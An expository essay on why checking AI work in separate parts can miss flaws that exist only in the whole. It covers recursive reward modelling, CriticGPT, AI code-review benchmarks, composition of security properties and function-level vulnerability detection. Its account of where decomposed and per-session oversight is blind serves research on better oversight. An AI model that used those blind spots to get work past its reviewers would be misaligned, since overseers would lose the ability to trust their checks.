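# Properties of a whole that checks of its parts cannot detect, and what they mean for overseeing AI

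## How oversight by parts works, and what it can miss

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that asks how people can judge AI work too long or too difficult for them to judge unaided. The question arises because companies train language models on human judgement, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model then trains to produce answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF works only as far as people can tell good answers from bad, which is hard with a program of fifty thousand lines or a short proof in a field they do not know. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, which is that coding systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it.

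The overseer is the person, sometimes helped by AI, who decides whether a piece of AI work is acceptable. A common approach to oversight is decomposition, which means splitting a task, or the evaluation of a task, into parts that people or models handle separately. A local judgement is a verdict on one part from a judge who does not see the rest, such as a reviewer who reads only one function of a program.

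There are good reasons to split work into parts before checking it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,800 past code changes, each with a bug that people had confirmed, and had AI reviewers look for the bugs. The reviewers did worse on larger changes, with 41% lower odds of detection for each standard deviation increase in the number of changed lines (on a logarithmic scale). They therefore suggest that developers split unrelated changes into smaller ones.

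An overseer who checks work in parts must also combine the verdicts on those parts into a verdict on the whole, and for some properties no way of combining them gives the right answer. For example, two systems that are each secure on their own can leak a secret when connected. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, warns that even correct research outputs could lead to an overconfident safety assessment if someone combines them wrongly.

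### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a way to judge work that a person cannot evaluate unaided. It builds on ordinary reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The ordinary method fails when the user cannot evaluate the outcome. Their examples of outcomes that are hard to evaluate include machine code, a corporate network, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear late.

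In the recursive version, the user first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task simple enough for the user to judge without help. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, and in general $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate $A_k$. The help might be a summary, some background information, or the answer to a sub-problem the user has set. The scheme relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, each assistant has an easier job than the agent whose work it helps to judge.

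Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a fantasy novel. To give feedback, the user would have to read the whole book and assess its quality, which is slow and expensive. So an assistant summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, summarises character development and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, and the user can train the assistant to do them with reward modelling.

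Recursive reward modelling divides the evaluation but not the work being evaluated. In the novel example, a single agent writes the whole book, and the evaluation is divided by aspect rather than by chapter. The assistant that summarises the plot therefore has to read the whole book. (OpenAI's later experiment with book summaries did divide the text itself.) Such an assistant can still miss problems in how two aspects interact. For example, the plot may be coherent and the comic prose may flow, but the comedy may ruin a scene meant to create dread.

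Leike and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that the division of the evaluation has to be exhaustive, because the new agent might push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent propose the division while another looks for omissions, or that the user judge the division by its real-world results. Their 2018 proposal presents both as suggestions for research and does not test either.

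The assistant can also act as a critic. When an agent proposes a plan $x$, the assistant names the largest weakness $y$ it can find, and the person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how serious it is. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ mean "the plan still passes once the person has considered $y$". The agent then needs a plan that passes whatever weakness the assistant names, or $\exists x\,\forall y\,\varphi(x,y)$. The weakness could involve several steps, such as a clash between step 3 and step 40, and the person would only have to check the clash rather than find it. This makes recursive reward modelling less vulnerable to emergent properties than a scheme that relies only on local judgements. However, the critic must be able to find the clash, and the weakness must fit into a statement a person can check.

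There is some evidence that checking a critique is the easier job. In an experiment in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged AI-written critiques of answers to mathematics and English exam questions that were too hard for most of them. Their accuracy was 1.6 to 7.0 percentage points higher than the AI's one stage earlier. These gains are modest, and the questions had known answers. Work without a clear test of success is harder. The January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, about research at Anthropic, reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though they were the focus of the company's scalable oversight research for much of 2025. It also notes that people could still read and understand what the models of that time produced.

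### What makes a property emergent

Write the whole piece of work as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Judge $i$ sees only the part $x_i$ and returns a short verdict $f_i(x_i)$, for instance "pass" or "fail". A rule $g$ takes the $n$ verdicts and returns an answer about the whole. The property $P$ is emergent for this scheme if no rule $g$ satisfies

$$P(x) = g\big(f_1(x_1), \dots, f_n(x_n)\big) \quad \text{for every possible } x.$$

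An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is whether there could be two works such that only one has the property but each judge gives both the same verdict. If such a pair exists, $g$ receives the same input for both works and must be wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, each combination of verdicts goes with only one answer, so $g$ can be a lookup table. The test doesn't restrict how $g$ combines the verdicts, so if a property fails it, no way of combining those verdicts can always determine whether a work has the property.

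The definition above is adapted from *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (Reich, 2018). Reich calls a property compositional if some function computes its value for the whole from its values for the parts, and emergent otherwise. Mass is compositional because the masses of the parts add up. Reich's examples of emergent properties are security and the resonance frequency of an electrical circuit. No single coil or capacitor has a resonance frequency, but an engineer can calculate the circuit's from the coil's inductance and the capacitor's capacitance. Whether a property is emergent therefore depends on how the work is divided and what is reported about each part, which is why the definition includes the verdicts.

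The smallest example has two parts, each a bit (0 or 1), whose sum must be even. Both values can occur in a pair with an even sum, so a judge who sees only one bit has no grounds to fail it.

| Pair | Is the sum even? | Verdicts if judges say whether the bit is acceptable | Reports if judges give the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | yes | pass, pass | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | no | pass, pass | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | no | pass, pass | 1, 0 |
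| 1, 1 | yes | pass, pass | 1, 1 |

Both judges report "pass" for all four pairs, so no rule can separate the good pairs from the bad using these reports. If each judge reports the bit instead, $g$ adds the two bits, checks whether the total is even, and is always right. Whether the property is emergent therefore depends on what the judges report, even when the pairs are the same.

The rule for combining verdicts matters too. Suppose the judges agree on a code in which "pass" stands for 0 and "fail" for 1. A rule that accepts the pair when the two verdicts match is always right. The more natural rule, "accept if all parts pass", wrongly rejects the pair 1, 1. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) showed that weighting the votes doesn't help either. Say the rule accepts when $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2 > \theta$. Accepting 0, 0 requires $\theta < 0$. Rejecting the mixed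 pairs requires $\alpha \le \theta$ and $\beta \le \theta$, so $\alpha + \beta \le 2\theta < \theta$, since $\theta$ is negative. But accepting 1, 1 requires $\alpha + \beta > \theta$, a contradiction.

Minsky and Papert also proved more generally that, for any number of bits, a weighted vote can determine whether the count of ones is odd only if at least one of the checks behind the vote depends on every bit. But a clerk who keeps a running total can get the answer by looking at one bit at a time. So when a vote on the parts fails, a better rule for combining the reports is sometimes enough, without anyone having to look at everything at once.

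How one divides the work can matter just as much. Minsky and Papert show that small checks can determine whether a shape is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. For every two points in the shape, one checks that their midpoint is also in it, and the shape is convex exactly when every check passes. The parts here are overlapping triples of points. If one instead cuts the shape into separate tiles and checks whether each tile is convex, every tile can pass even though the whole shape is not convex, as when two rectangles form an L.

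In the two-bit case, one could also put both bits into one part or show the second judge the first bit. Either change amounts to an integration check, an added check that looks at the whole or at how the parts fit together. Composable properties don't need one. A property is composable if a whole is sure to have it whenever all its parts do, as with "contains no misspelt words". For these properties, "accept if all parts pass" never lets a bad whole through, provided the local verdicts are right. Local checks may still work for a property that is not composable if each part carries a certificate, extra information of the kind that machine-checked proofs use.

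### Three kinds of failure, and ordinary error

Local judges also make ordinary mistakes, and these add up. If each of 100 verdicts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. Leike and colleagues asked whether such mistakes by one assistant cause larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether training could dampen them, for example by having several agents check one another. More accurate judges would solve this problem but would not help in the two-bit case, where neither judge made a mistake.

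In a missing-context failure, the flaw is in one part, but a judge needs information from another part to recognise it. For example, a line of code might divide by a number that a function in a different file sometimes returns as zero. Failures like this are common. In *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 80 software engineers verified comments on code changes and recorded how much context a reviewer needed to make each one. Of 1,505 valid comments, 754 required only the block of changed lines, 518 required the rest of the file, and 233 required the wider repository or the description of the change. The changed block alone was therefore not enough for about half of them. The true share may well be higher, because the set contains only problems that a human reviewer or one of six AI models had already found.

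Yang and colleagues also found that only 46.1% of the bugs in their open-source tasks were visible in the change itself, compared with 22.8% in tasks from two large company repositories. AI reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the change. Missing context, in the strict sense, doesn't explain all the other bugs, since finding some of them requires running the code or knowing how an outside library behaves.

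Showing the judge everything only partly solves the problem of missing context. In the runs that Yang and colleagues examined, the AI reviewer opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time, commented on that file 80.2% of the time and identified the bug 56.2% of the time. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change were both wrong about what the code did. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results from adding snippets of related code to the prompt. With one retrieval method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 42.9% of the issues, the same as without the snippets. With another, its rate fell to 35.8%, while Qwen3-Coder's rose from 27.4% to 45.9%.

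In an interaction, unlike a case of missing context, each part is acceptable by its own standard and only the combination is wrong. In the pair 0, 1, changing either bit corrects the sum, so neither bit can be singled out as the error. The same thing happens in software when one function locks file A and then file B, while another locks B and then A. If both run at the same moment, each can wait forever for the other, and a programmer could fix the problem by changing either one. Whether a problem counts as an interaction or as missing context depends on convention, however. Once a project adopts the rule "always lock A first", the second function is wrong, and a judge who knows the rule can fail it without seeing the first. Turning an interaction into a local fault in this way is often the easiest fix, but someone has to have foreseen the interaction.

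Dispersed evidence consists of many signs spread over the parts, each too weak to report alone. Reviewers have good reason to stay silent about weak signs, because false alarms cost time and trust. Trębacz and colleagues weigh what a finding would save if it is correct against the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. Write $p$ for the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ for the saving, $V$ for the cost of checking and $F$ for the harm of a false alarm. Reporting is then worthwhile when

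$$pS - (1-p)F > V.$$

Suppose a correct finding saves ten hours, checking any finding takes one, and a false alarm wastes another two. Reporting a finding then saves time on average only if it is more than 25% likely to be correct. Now suppose a certain design flaw has a 1% prior probability, and ten files each contain an independent sign that doubles the odds of it. If ten judges see one file each, every judge puts the probability of the flaw at about 2% and rightly reports nothing, so the overseer receives ten clean reports. Someone who saw all ten signs would put the probability at about 91%.

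Weighted voting can recover evidence dispersed across the parts if the judges are allowed to report how strong each sign is. Minsky and Papert note that a weighted sum with a threshold is the best decision procedure when the pieces of evidence are independent. That procedure fails for the two bits because the answer depends on how they interact. Detecting an interaction may require a different kind of rule for combining the reports, or a judge who sees both parts.

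### CriticGPT and what followed

OpenAI acknowledged this gap in 2024, when it introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they mentioned the inserted bug, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on those ratings. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers preferred critiques from a person working with CriticGPT over those from a person alone more than 60% of the time.

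In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the work focused on "errors that can be pointed out in one place" and that dispersed errors remained to be tackled. McAleese and colleagues likewise wrote that they had not investigated bugs spread over many lines. CriticGPT's design probably contributed to this focus. It attached each comment to a passage quoted from the answer, and most of its training examples contained a bug that someone had deliberately inserted. The answers were also short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and did not know whether it would work for later steps.

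OpenAI has since widened what the reviewer can see. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier attempts gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code, so it missed context from the rest of the codebase and how a change interacts with its dependencies. Their reviewer can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it for review improved it further. By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. With this wider context, a single reviewer could notice interactions and add up weak signs. However, the team accepted somewhat fewer detections in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they give no separate figure for dispersed errors.

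Detection has improved quickly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of the open-source tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Dividing the review among several AI agents had no consistent effect. When GPT-5.6 Sol could delegate lines of inquiry to sub-agents, its success rate rose from 49.0% to 55.0% on bugs that people had found only after accepting the change, but fell from 65.6% to 61.9% on bugs that people had caught beforehand. The cost more than tripled in both cases.

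These figures are probably more informative about faults with a definite location than about dispersed ones. About half of the bugs came from human reviewers' comments on the code. For the others, Yang and colleagues traced each repair back to the changes that had last touched the repaired lines, and kept the cases where a single change accounted for the largest share of those lines. A fault built up over a dozen changes would have had little chance of entering the benchmark.

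## Two secure systems that leak a secret when joined

In computer security, one can prove that checking two systems separately is not enough to show that they are secure together. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), in a report for the European Union's network security agency, give a simple example in which two systems encrypt the same message. One sends the encrypted text over a public channel and keeps the key secret. The other sends the key over a public channel and keeps the encrypted text secret. Each system on its own keeps the message confidential, but if both use the same key, anyone who listens to both channels can read the message.

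Suppose the message is 1011 and the key, chosen at random, is 0110. A simple cipher compares the two position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), and here it gives 1101. Someone who sees only 1101 learns nothing about the message, because each of the sixteen possible messages would produce 1101 under exactly one of the sixteen equally likely keys. The key alone reveals nothing either, since it has no connection to the message. Someone who has both can recover the message by applying the operation again:

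$$1101 \oplus 0110 = 1011.$$

Now suppose that each system receives its key from outside, and that the second system receives a different random key, 0011. The listener calculates $1101 \oplus 0011 = 1110$, which is wrong, and learns nothing. Each system is the same in the safe arrangement as in the leaky one, so judges who each inspect one system will return the same verdicts in both arrangements. No rule for combining those verdicts can distinguish the arrangements. The judges don't know whether the keys are the same, because that depends on how the systems are connected. Danezis and colleagues conclude that designers have to evaluate how they combine the components as well as the components themselves.

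### Defining secrecy

A more general result requires a definition of secrecy. In the 1980s, researchers studied computers whose users had different security clearances. Two levels, secret and public, are enough here. Goguen and Meseguer proposed noninterference in 1982, which requires that what secret users do must not change what public users see. Let $w$ be a sequence of inputs from all users, let $\text{purge}(w)$ be the same sequence without the secret inputs, and let $\text{pub}(w)$ be the outputs that public users see when the system receives $w$. The system satisfies noninterference if

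$$\text{pub}(w) = \text{pub}(\text{purge}(w)) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

This definition also covers leaks through channels that nobody designed for communication. *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding* (Alvim, 2011) gives the example of a secret user who can grant or withdraw a public user's permission to write to a file. The public user tries to write, and reads success as 1 and refusal as 0. The secret user can then send any message one bit at a time, without the public user opening a secret file.

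Noninterference is often too strict, however. A hospital that publishes the average age of its patients violates it, because a change to one confidential record can change the published figure. Encryption with a fixed key violates it too, since a different message gives a different encrypted text. The definition also applies only to deterministic systems, in which the inputs determine the outputs. In 1986, Sutherland proposed a weaker requirement, now usually called nondeducibility. It requires that nothing public users see lets them rule out any sequence of secret inputs. The encrypted text 1101 meets this requirement when the key is random, because every message remains possible.

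### McCullough's counterexample

In the late 1980s Daryl McCullough, of Odyssey Research Associates, showed that nondeducibility is not composable. Alvim reports the same result for noninterference, but it applies to extensions of noninterference to systems that can behave in more than one way on the same inputs. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) points out that for the deterministic machines in Goguen and Meseguer's definition, noninterference is equivalent to a stricter property that does compose.

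Brackin and colleagues, including McCullough, describe a counterexample with two systems, A and B. System A can receive secret signals and can send them at any time. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal. It then prints "odd" or "even" for public users, depending on how many secret signals it sent or received before "stop". System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of sending it.

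A satisfies nondeducibility on its own. If a public user sees "odd", one secret input may have arrived, or none may have arrived and A sent one signal itself. Whatever the secret inputs were, an extra signal from A could have changed the count from even to odd or back, so the user cannot rule out any combination of secret inputs. The same is true of B.

When the two systems are connected, A's secret signals go to B, B's go to A, and B receives its "stop" from A. A signal between the systems raises both counts by one, but a secret input from outside raises only one of them.

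| Secret signals between A and B | Secret inputs to A from outside | A prints | B prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 4 | 0 | even | even |
| 3 | 1 | even | odd |
| 4 | 1 | odd | even |

A public user who sees only one of the two printed words still learns nothing. But the words always match when no secret input has come from outside, so a mismatch proves that at least one has. If $k$ signals pass between the systems, and $a$ and $b$ secret inputs reach A and B from outside, the counts are $k+a$ and $k+b$, so comparing the two words reveals whether $a+b$ is odd. This is the two-bit sum from the previous section, with each system's output as one of the bits.

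Even a one-bit leak can be harmful, because a malicious program on the secret side could send a message over many runs by choosing when to enter an input and when to hold it back. Brackin and colleagues add that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

The leak depends on signals travelling in both directions. If B sent its secret signals somewhere other than A, it could change its own count without changing A's, and a mismatch would prove nothing. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback between the parts. So if an overseer knows that information flows through a system in only one direction, correct checks of the parts are enough to establish this property for the whole.

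### A program that passes the test and leaks everything

Feedback between a program and its user can also defeat nondeducibility. Alvim describes a program that Wittbold and Johnson published in 1990. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random bit $x$.
2. Show $x$ to the secret user.
3. Take a bit $y$ from the secret user.
4. Show $x \oplus y$ to the public user.

For any output and any $y$, some value of $x$ would produce that output from that $y$, so the public user can never work out $y$ and the program satisfies nondeducibility. In effect, the program encrypts $y$ with the key $x$, but the secret user sees the key before choosing $y$. The secret user can therefore send one bit $m$ per round without error by entering $y = x \oplus m$, because the public user then sees $x \oplus x \oplus m = m$. For example, if the message is 1, 0, 1 and the random bits are 0, 1, 1, the secret user enters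 1, 1, 0 and the public user reads 1, 0, 1.

The public user still doesn't know what the secret user typed. The secret user conveys the message through a strategy, the rule for choosing $y$ once $x$ is known. Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed a stronger requirement, nondeducibility on strategies, under which public users must not be able to rule out any strategy that secret users might follow. A judge who approved the program under the older definition would have applied it correctly, but the definition was too weak because it ignored how a user might respond to the program's outputs.

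### Why inspecting single runs is not enough

A run is a record of what went into a system and what came out on one occasion. An overseer can check many properties one run at a time. For example, a program never prints a password if no possible run contains a printed password. But an overseer can't check secrecy this way. Suppose an engineer builds a version of system A that never sends secret signals of its own. Every run of this version is also a possible run of the original, so comparing its runs with the original specification will reveal nothing wrong. Yet removing this possible behaviour creates a leak, because the count now includes only secret inputs, and a public user who sees "odd" can tell that at least one arrived.

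McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* (1994) uses a similar argument to prove that no test of single runs can capture this kind of secrecy. In one system, every run is possible, so public behaviour reveals nothing about secret behaviour. A second system has only the runs in which each secret input reappears as a public output one step later, so it leaks every secret input. Each run of the second system is also a run of the first, so if all the first system's runs pass a test, all the second system's runs pass it too.

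Secrecy in this sense is therefore a property of the whole set of possible runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named such properties hyperproperties. Showing that a deterministic system violates noninterference requires two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs. Showing that a system violates nondeducibility requires proving that some run is impossible, which no one can do from past runs alone. An overseer who reads an AI agent's logs one session at a time likewise cannot show that the agent violates a property of this kind.

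### Restrictiveness and its price

The remedy in McCullough (1990), *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, is a stricter requirement on each part, called restrictiveness. Any system built by connecting restrictive parts is itself restrictive. The definition concerns a system's internal states. Call two states equivalent if they differ only in secret information. In the version that Brackin and colleagues give, a system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

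- It accepts every input in every state.
- If two equivalent states receive inputs with the same public part, they lead to equivalent states.
- If a state can produce some output, any equivalent state can produce outputs with the same public part, and the resulting states are again equivalent.

The second condition means that a secret input may not change the public part of the state, even briefly. This rules out system B. Suppose B's count is even when a secret input arrives, and "stop" follows immediately. B has no time to send another signal, so it prints "odd", whereas without the secret input it would have printed "even". System A avoids this problem because it sends "stop" itself and can always send another secret signal first. Nondeducibility requires only that some possible run would hide the secret input, while restrictiveness requires that the system can still hide it whatever arrives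 next. A judge who applies the stricter rule can therefore reject B without knowing anything about A, even though the leak appears only when the two are joined.

The proof that restrictiveness composes tracks the signals between the parts. Suppose two states of the joined system differ only in secret information, and A produces an output in the first. Because A is restrictive, it can produce outputs with the same public part in the second. Any outputs sent to B therefore have the same public part in both cases, so B's states also remain equivalent. The same argument applies to signals from B to A, so the exchange never creates a difference that public users could see, however long it continues.

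Restrictiveness requires developers to reject or rebuild parts like B, even though B is harmless in many arrangements. The definition also doesn't apply to systems that sometimes refuse an input, although these aren't necessarily insecure. And because restrictiveness generalises noninterference, it still forbids the hospital from publishing its average. McLean recommends separability, a simpler property that is also preserved under feedback. It requires every possible secret behaviour to be compatible with every possible public behaviour. This is stricter in another way, since secret users could not even respond to public information.

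Another approach is to check the connections. In Chong and van der Meyden (2018), *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, a designer draws a graph of the components and the permitted flows of information between them. A connection can carry a filter, such as one that lets through an election result but not individual votes. Chong and van der Meyden prove for several examples, including an election system and a secure database, that the whole has the desired secrecy property if it respects the graph and a few trusted components pass local checks. This integration check allows the deliberate disclosures that noninterference forbids. Someone still has to ensure that information flows only along the permitted connections, which is difficult when components share a processor or memory.

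### Leaks through speculative execution

Processors can leak information through speculative execution. When a program reaches a condition that depends on a value that has not yet arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor undoes the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can use these traces to work out which memory addresses the program accessed. The family of attacks called Spectre works this way.

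*Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that leaks a secret only if the processor makes two kinds of wrong guess. The program sets a pointer to a secret value, then changes it to point to a public one. It then reaches a branch, a section of code that runs only if a condition holds, and here the condition is false. The code in the branch would read the value at the pointer and use it to choose a memory address.

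If the processor wrongly enters the branch but makes no other mistake, it reads the public value. If its only mistake is to assume that the latest change to the pointer doesn't matter, it skips the branch and reads nothing. If it makes both mistakes, it uses the old pointer to read the secret value, and the address it accesses next reveals the secret. An analyst who considers only wrong guesses about branches, or only wrong guesses about pointers, will pass the program despite seeing all of it. Their analysis is divided by type of attack, much as recursive reward modelling divides an evaluation by aspect, and it misses interactions for the same reason.

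Fabian and colleagues define security against these attacks as speculative noninterference, which requires that speculation reveal nothing beyond what ordinary execution already reveals. Let $s$ and $s'$ be two starting states with the same public data. Let $N(s)$ be what an attacker observes in ordinary execution, meaning the memory addresses accessed and the path through the code, and let $S(s)$ be the same with speculation. The program is secure if, for all such pairs,

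$$N(s) = N(s') \quad \text{implies} \quad S(s) = S(s').$$

This is again a hyperproperty, since checking a pair involves comparing runs from two starting states.

To cover interactions between guessing mechanisms, Fabian and colleagues model each mechanism separately, combine the models, and check the program against the combination. Each model must meet three conditions. First, a version in which the processor always guesses wrong must expose every leak that any pattern of guesses could cause. Second, deleting the speculative steps from a run must leave exactly the ordinary execution. Third, the symbolic version that the checking tool uses to cover many inputs at once must match the model's behaviour.

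When these conditions hold, a program that is secure under the combined model is also secure under each separate model. The reverse is false, as the program with the pointer shows. Checking a program against the combined model is therefore safe, but combining the verdicts from separate checks is not.

The team modelled five mechanisms and built 18 combinations of them. On small test programs, their tool, Spectector, found leaks from combined mechanisms that existing tools of the same type had missed. It also found places where compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, had added unnecessary protections. However, a proof of security covers only the mechanisms in the model. Researchers keep discovering mechanisms in existing processors that nobody outside the manufacturer knew about, and new processors often add or change mechanisms.

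## Software vulnerabilities that cannot be seen in a single function

McCullough designed systems A and B to prove that a leak can go undetected when each system is checked separately. Researchers can study how often something similar happens in ordinary software, because developers publish thousands of repaired security flaws along with the code before and after each repair. For each flaw, researchers can ask whether anyone could have recognised it from the piece of code that contained it alone.

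Machine-learning detectors of software vulnerabilities usually check one function at a time. A function is a named section of a program that does one job. It receives inputs, called arguments, and may return a result. If one function uses another, the first is the caller and the second is the callee. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, published at leading venues from 2020 to 2024. In 88% of them, the detector classifies a function as containing a security flaw or not using that function alone, which is a strictly local judgement.

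A missing check for a null pointer is a simple example. A pointer tells a program where in memory to find some data. A null pointer points nowhere, and a program that tries to read data through one usually crashes. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a flaw in the Linux kernel, listed as CVE-2025-21982 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One function calls a second to prepare a piece of text, receives a pointer to the text, and uses it without checking it. The second function relies on a third, which returns a null pointer if it cannot get enough memory. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, consistently classified the first function as safe when given only that function's code. When also given the code of the other two, it identified the missing check.

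### One flaw in detail

PJSIP is an open-source library that programs use to make calls over the internet. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-21723*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions up to 2.11.1 could read memory outside the intended area when they received a malformed message with several parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, locate the flaw in a short function named `pj_scan_get_char`, which reads one character of a message:

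1. Read the character at the current position.
2. If the character is zero, report a syntax error and stop.
3. Otherwise, move the position forward by one.
4. Skip any spaces, if the settings say so.
5. Return the character.

The function never checks whether the current position is still inside the message. If the position has passed the end, step 1 reads memory that belongs to something else. The function is harmless if its callers never let that happen. Whether it is vulnerable therefore depends on where the message ends, which is recorded in a data structure defined elsewhere, and on whether any caller can move the position beyond that point. The code that handles messages with several parts does so when it meets a malformed one.

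Assumptions like this are easy to get wrong. C programs often mark the end of a text with a zero, and step 2 stops at a zero. The library's documentation originally said that the scanner, the component that contains this function, would add the zero. According to a PJSIP ticket, the scanner did not do so, and the developers responded by changing the documentation to make the application responsible. Any caller written to follow the old documentation was therefore at risk, but someone who read only the caller or only the scanner might have seen nothing wrong.

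### How often outside facts decide the verdict

Risse and colleagues measured how common such vulnerabilities are. They randomly selected 100 functions labeled as vulnerable from each of three widely used code collections, BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two security researchers from the team independently read all 300, along with the fix and any public report of each flaw. The work took more than 150 hours.

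The researchers first checked whether each function was really the source of a vulnerability, and found that only 151 were. Many of the others had merely been changed in the same repair, for instance to supply an extra argument that the repaired function now needed. For each of the 151, they then asked whether someone could accurately identify the flaw from the function alone. Their independent answers agreed 98% of the time, and after discussing the rest, they concluded that the function alone was not enough in any of the 151 cases.

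They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled as secure, looking for surroundings that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. Each of these could therefore appear in two programs, one safe and one unsafe, and a judge who saw only the function would have to give the same verdict on both. So by the definition given earlier, security is an emergent property when judges see one function at a time. However, the researchers invented these surroundings and did not check whether any real program contains them.

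Detectors that see only one function have nevertheless scored well on some of these collections. To find out why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order. On BigVul it scored 0.86 on a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while the best published detector scored 0.96. On DiverseVul the simple model scored only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best published detector. BigVul's vulnerable functions evidently differ from its secure ones in vocabulary, and a detector can use this difference to score well without analysing the flaws themselves. An overseer who chose a single-function detector by its BigVul score might therefore get one that had learned only the vocabulary.

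*Graph Is the Verifier*, from July 2026, gives a lower figure for how often context is necessary. Claude Opus 4.8 examined a sample of 138 vulnerable functions, each with a summary of the confirmed defect, and judged whether the function's own code was enough for a verdict. It found that 99 of them (72%) required evidence from elsewhere. The two studies categorized the missing evidence slightly differently, but in both, most of it was in other functions or in what callers pass to the function.

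| Where the missing evidence lies | Risse and colleagues (151 functions) | *Graph Is the Verifier* (99 functions) |
|---|---|---|
| Other functions, mainly callees | 48% | 60% |
| Arguments, or checks by callers | 42% | 19% |
| Earlier code that the data passes through | no such category | 8% |
| Type definitions and global values | 8% | 13% |
| The computer on which the program runs | 1% | no such category |

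Chance does not explain the gap between 100% and 72%. If even 2% of the vulnerable functions in the older collections had been self-contained, a sample of 151 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The difference in the standard of proof is a more likely explanation. Risse and colleagues counted a flaw as visible only if the function's code was enough to prove it, which it rarely is, because a caller might always rule out the dangerous input. Claude already knew what the defect was. A missing check is easy to recognise as the cause once someone has pointed it out, so this method probably understates how much context a reviewer without that hint would need. The samples also differ, because the 138 functions come from a corpus built on PrimeVul, a newer collection that favours repairs confined to a single function and may therefore leave out flaws that span several.

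The 100% figure is therefore best read as how often a single function is not enough to prove that a program is vulnerable, which is a strict test. The 72% figure is closer to how often someone who has been told about a flaw would still have to look outside the function to confirm it. Neither study measured how often a reviewer who saw only the function would at least suspect the flaw, which matters more if someone else can follow up.

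Most of these flaws count as missing context rather than interactions, because the researchers identified one function as faulty and a judge would need information from outside it to see why. This seems right for the Linux flaw. The callee may legitimately return a null pointer, so the mistake is the caller's. The PJSIP flaw is less clear. Its entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, *CVE-2022-21723*, lists `pj_scan_get_char` among the functions that the repair changed, but a check in the caller could also have prevented the bad read. When a check in either function would have removed the flaw, Risse and colleagues blamed the callee. Labelling requires some rule of this kind, but it turns interactions into missing context by convention, so the number of interactions in their sample is unknown.

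### Giving the judge more code

Showing a model the code around a function does not necessarily help it judge whether the function is vulnerable. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, on three collections of functions. Each model was given either the function alone or the function together with the functions that call it, the functions it calls and the global variables it uses (values that many parts of a program can share). Half of the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The extra code lowered accuracy in all six comparisons. On PrimeVul, for example, UniXcoder's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.2%. However, the input was limited to 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words), including the function itself, which often left little room for the extra code. The result may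 not apply to models that can read far more.

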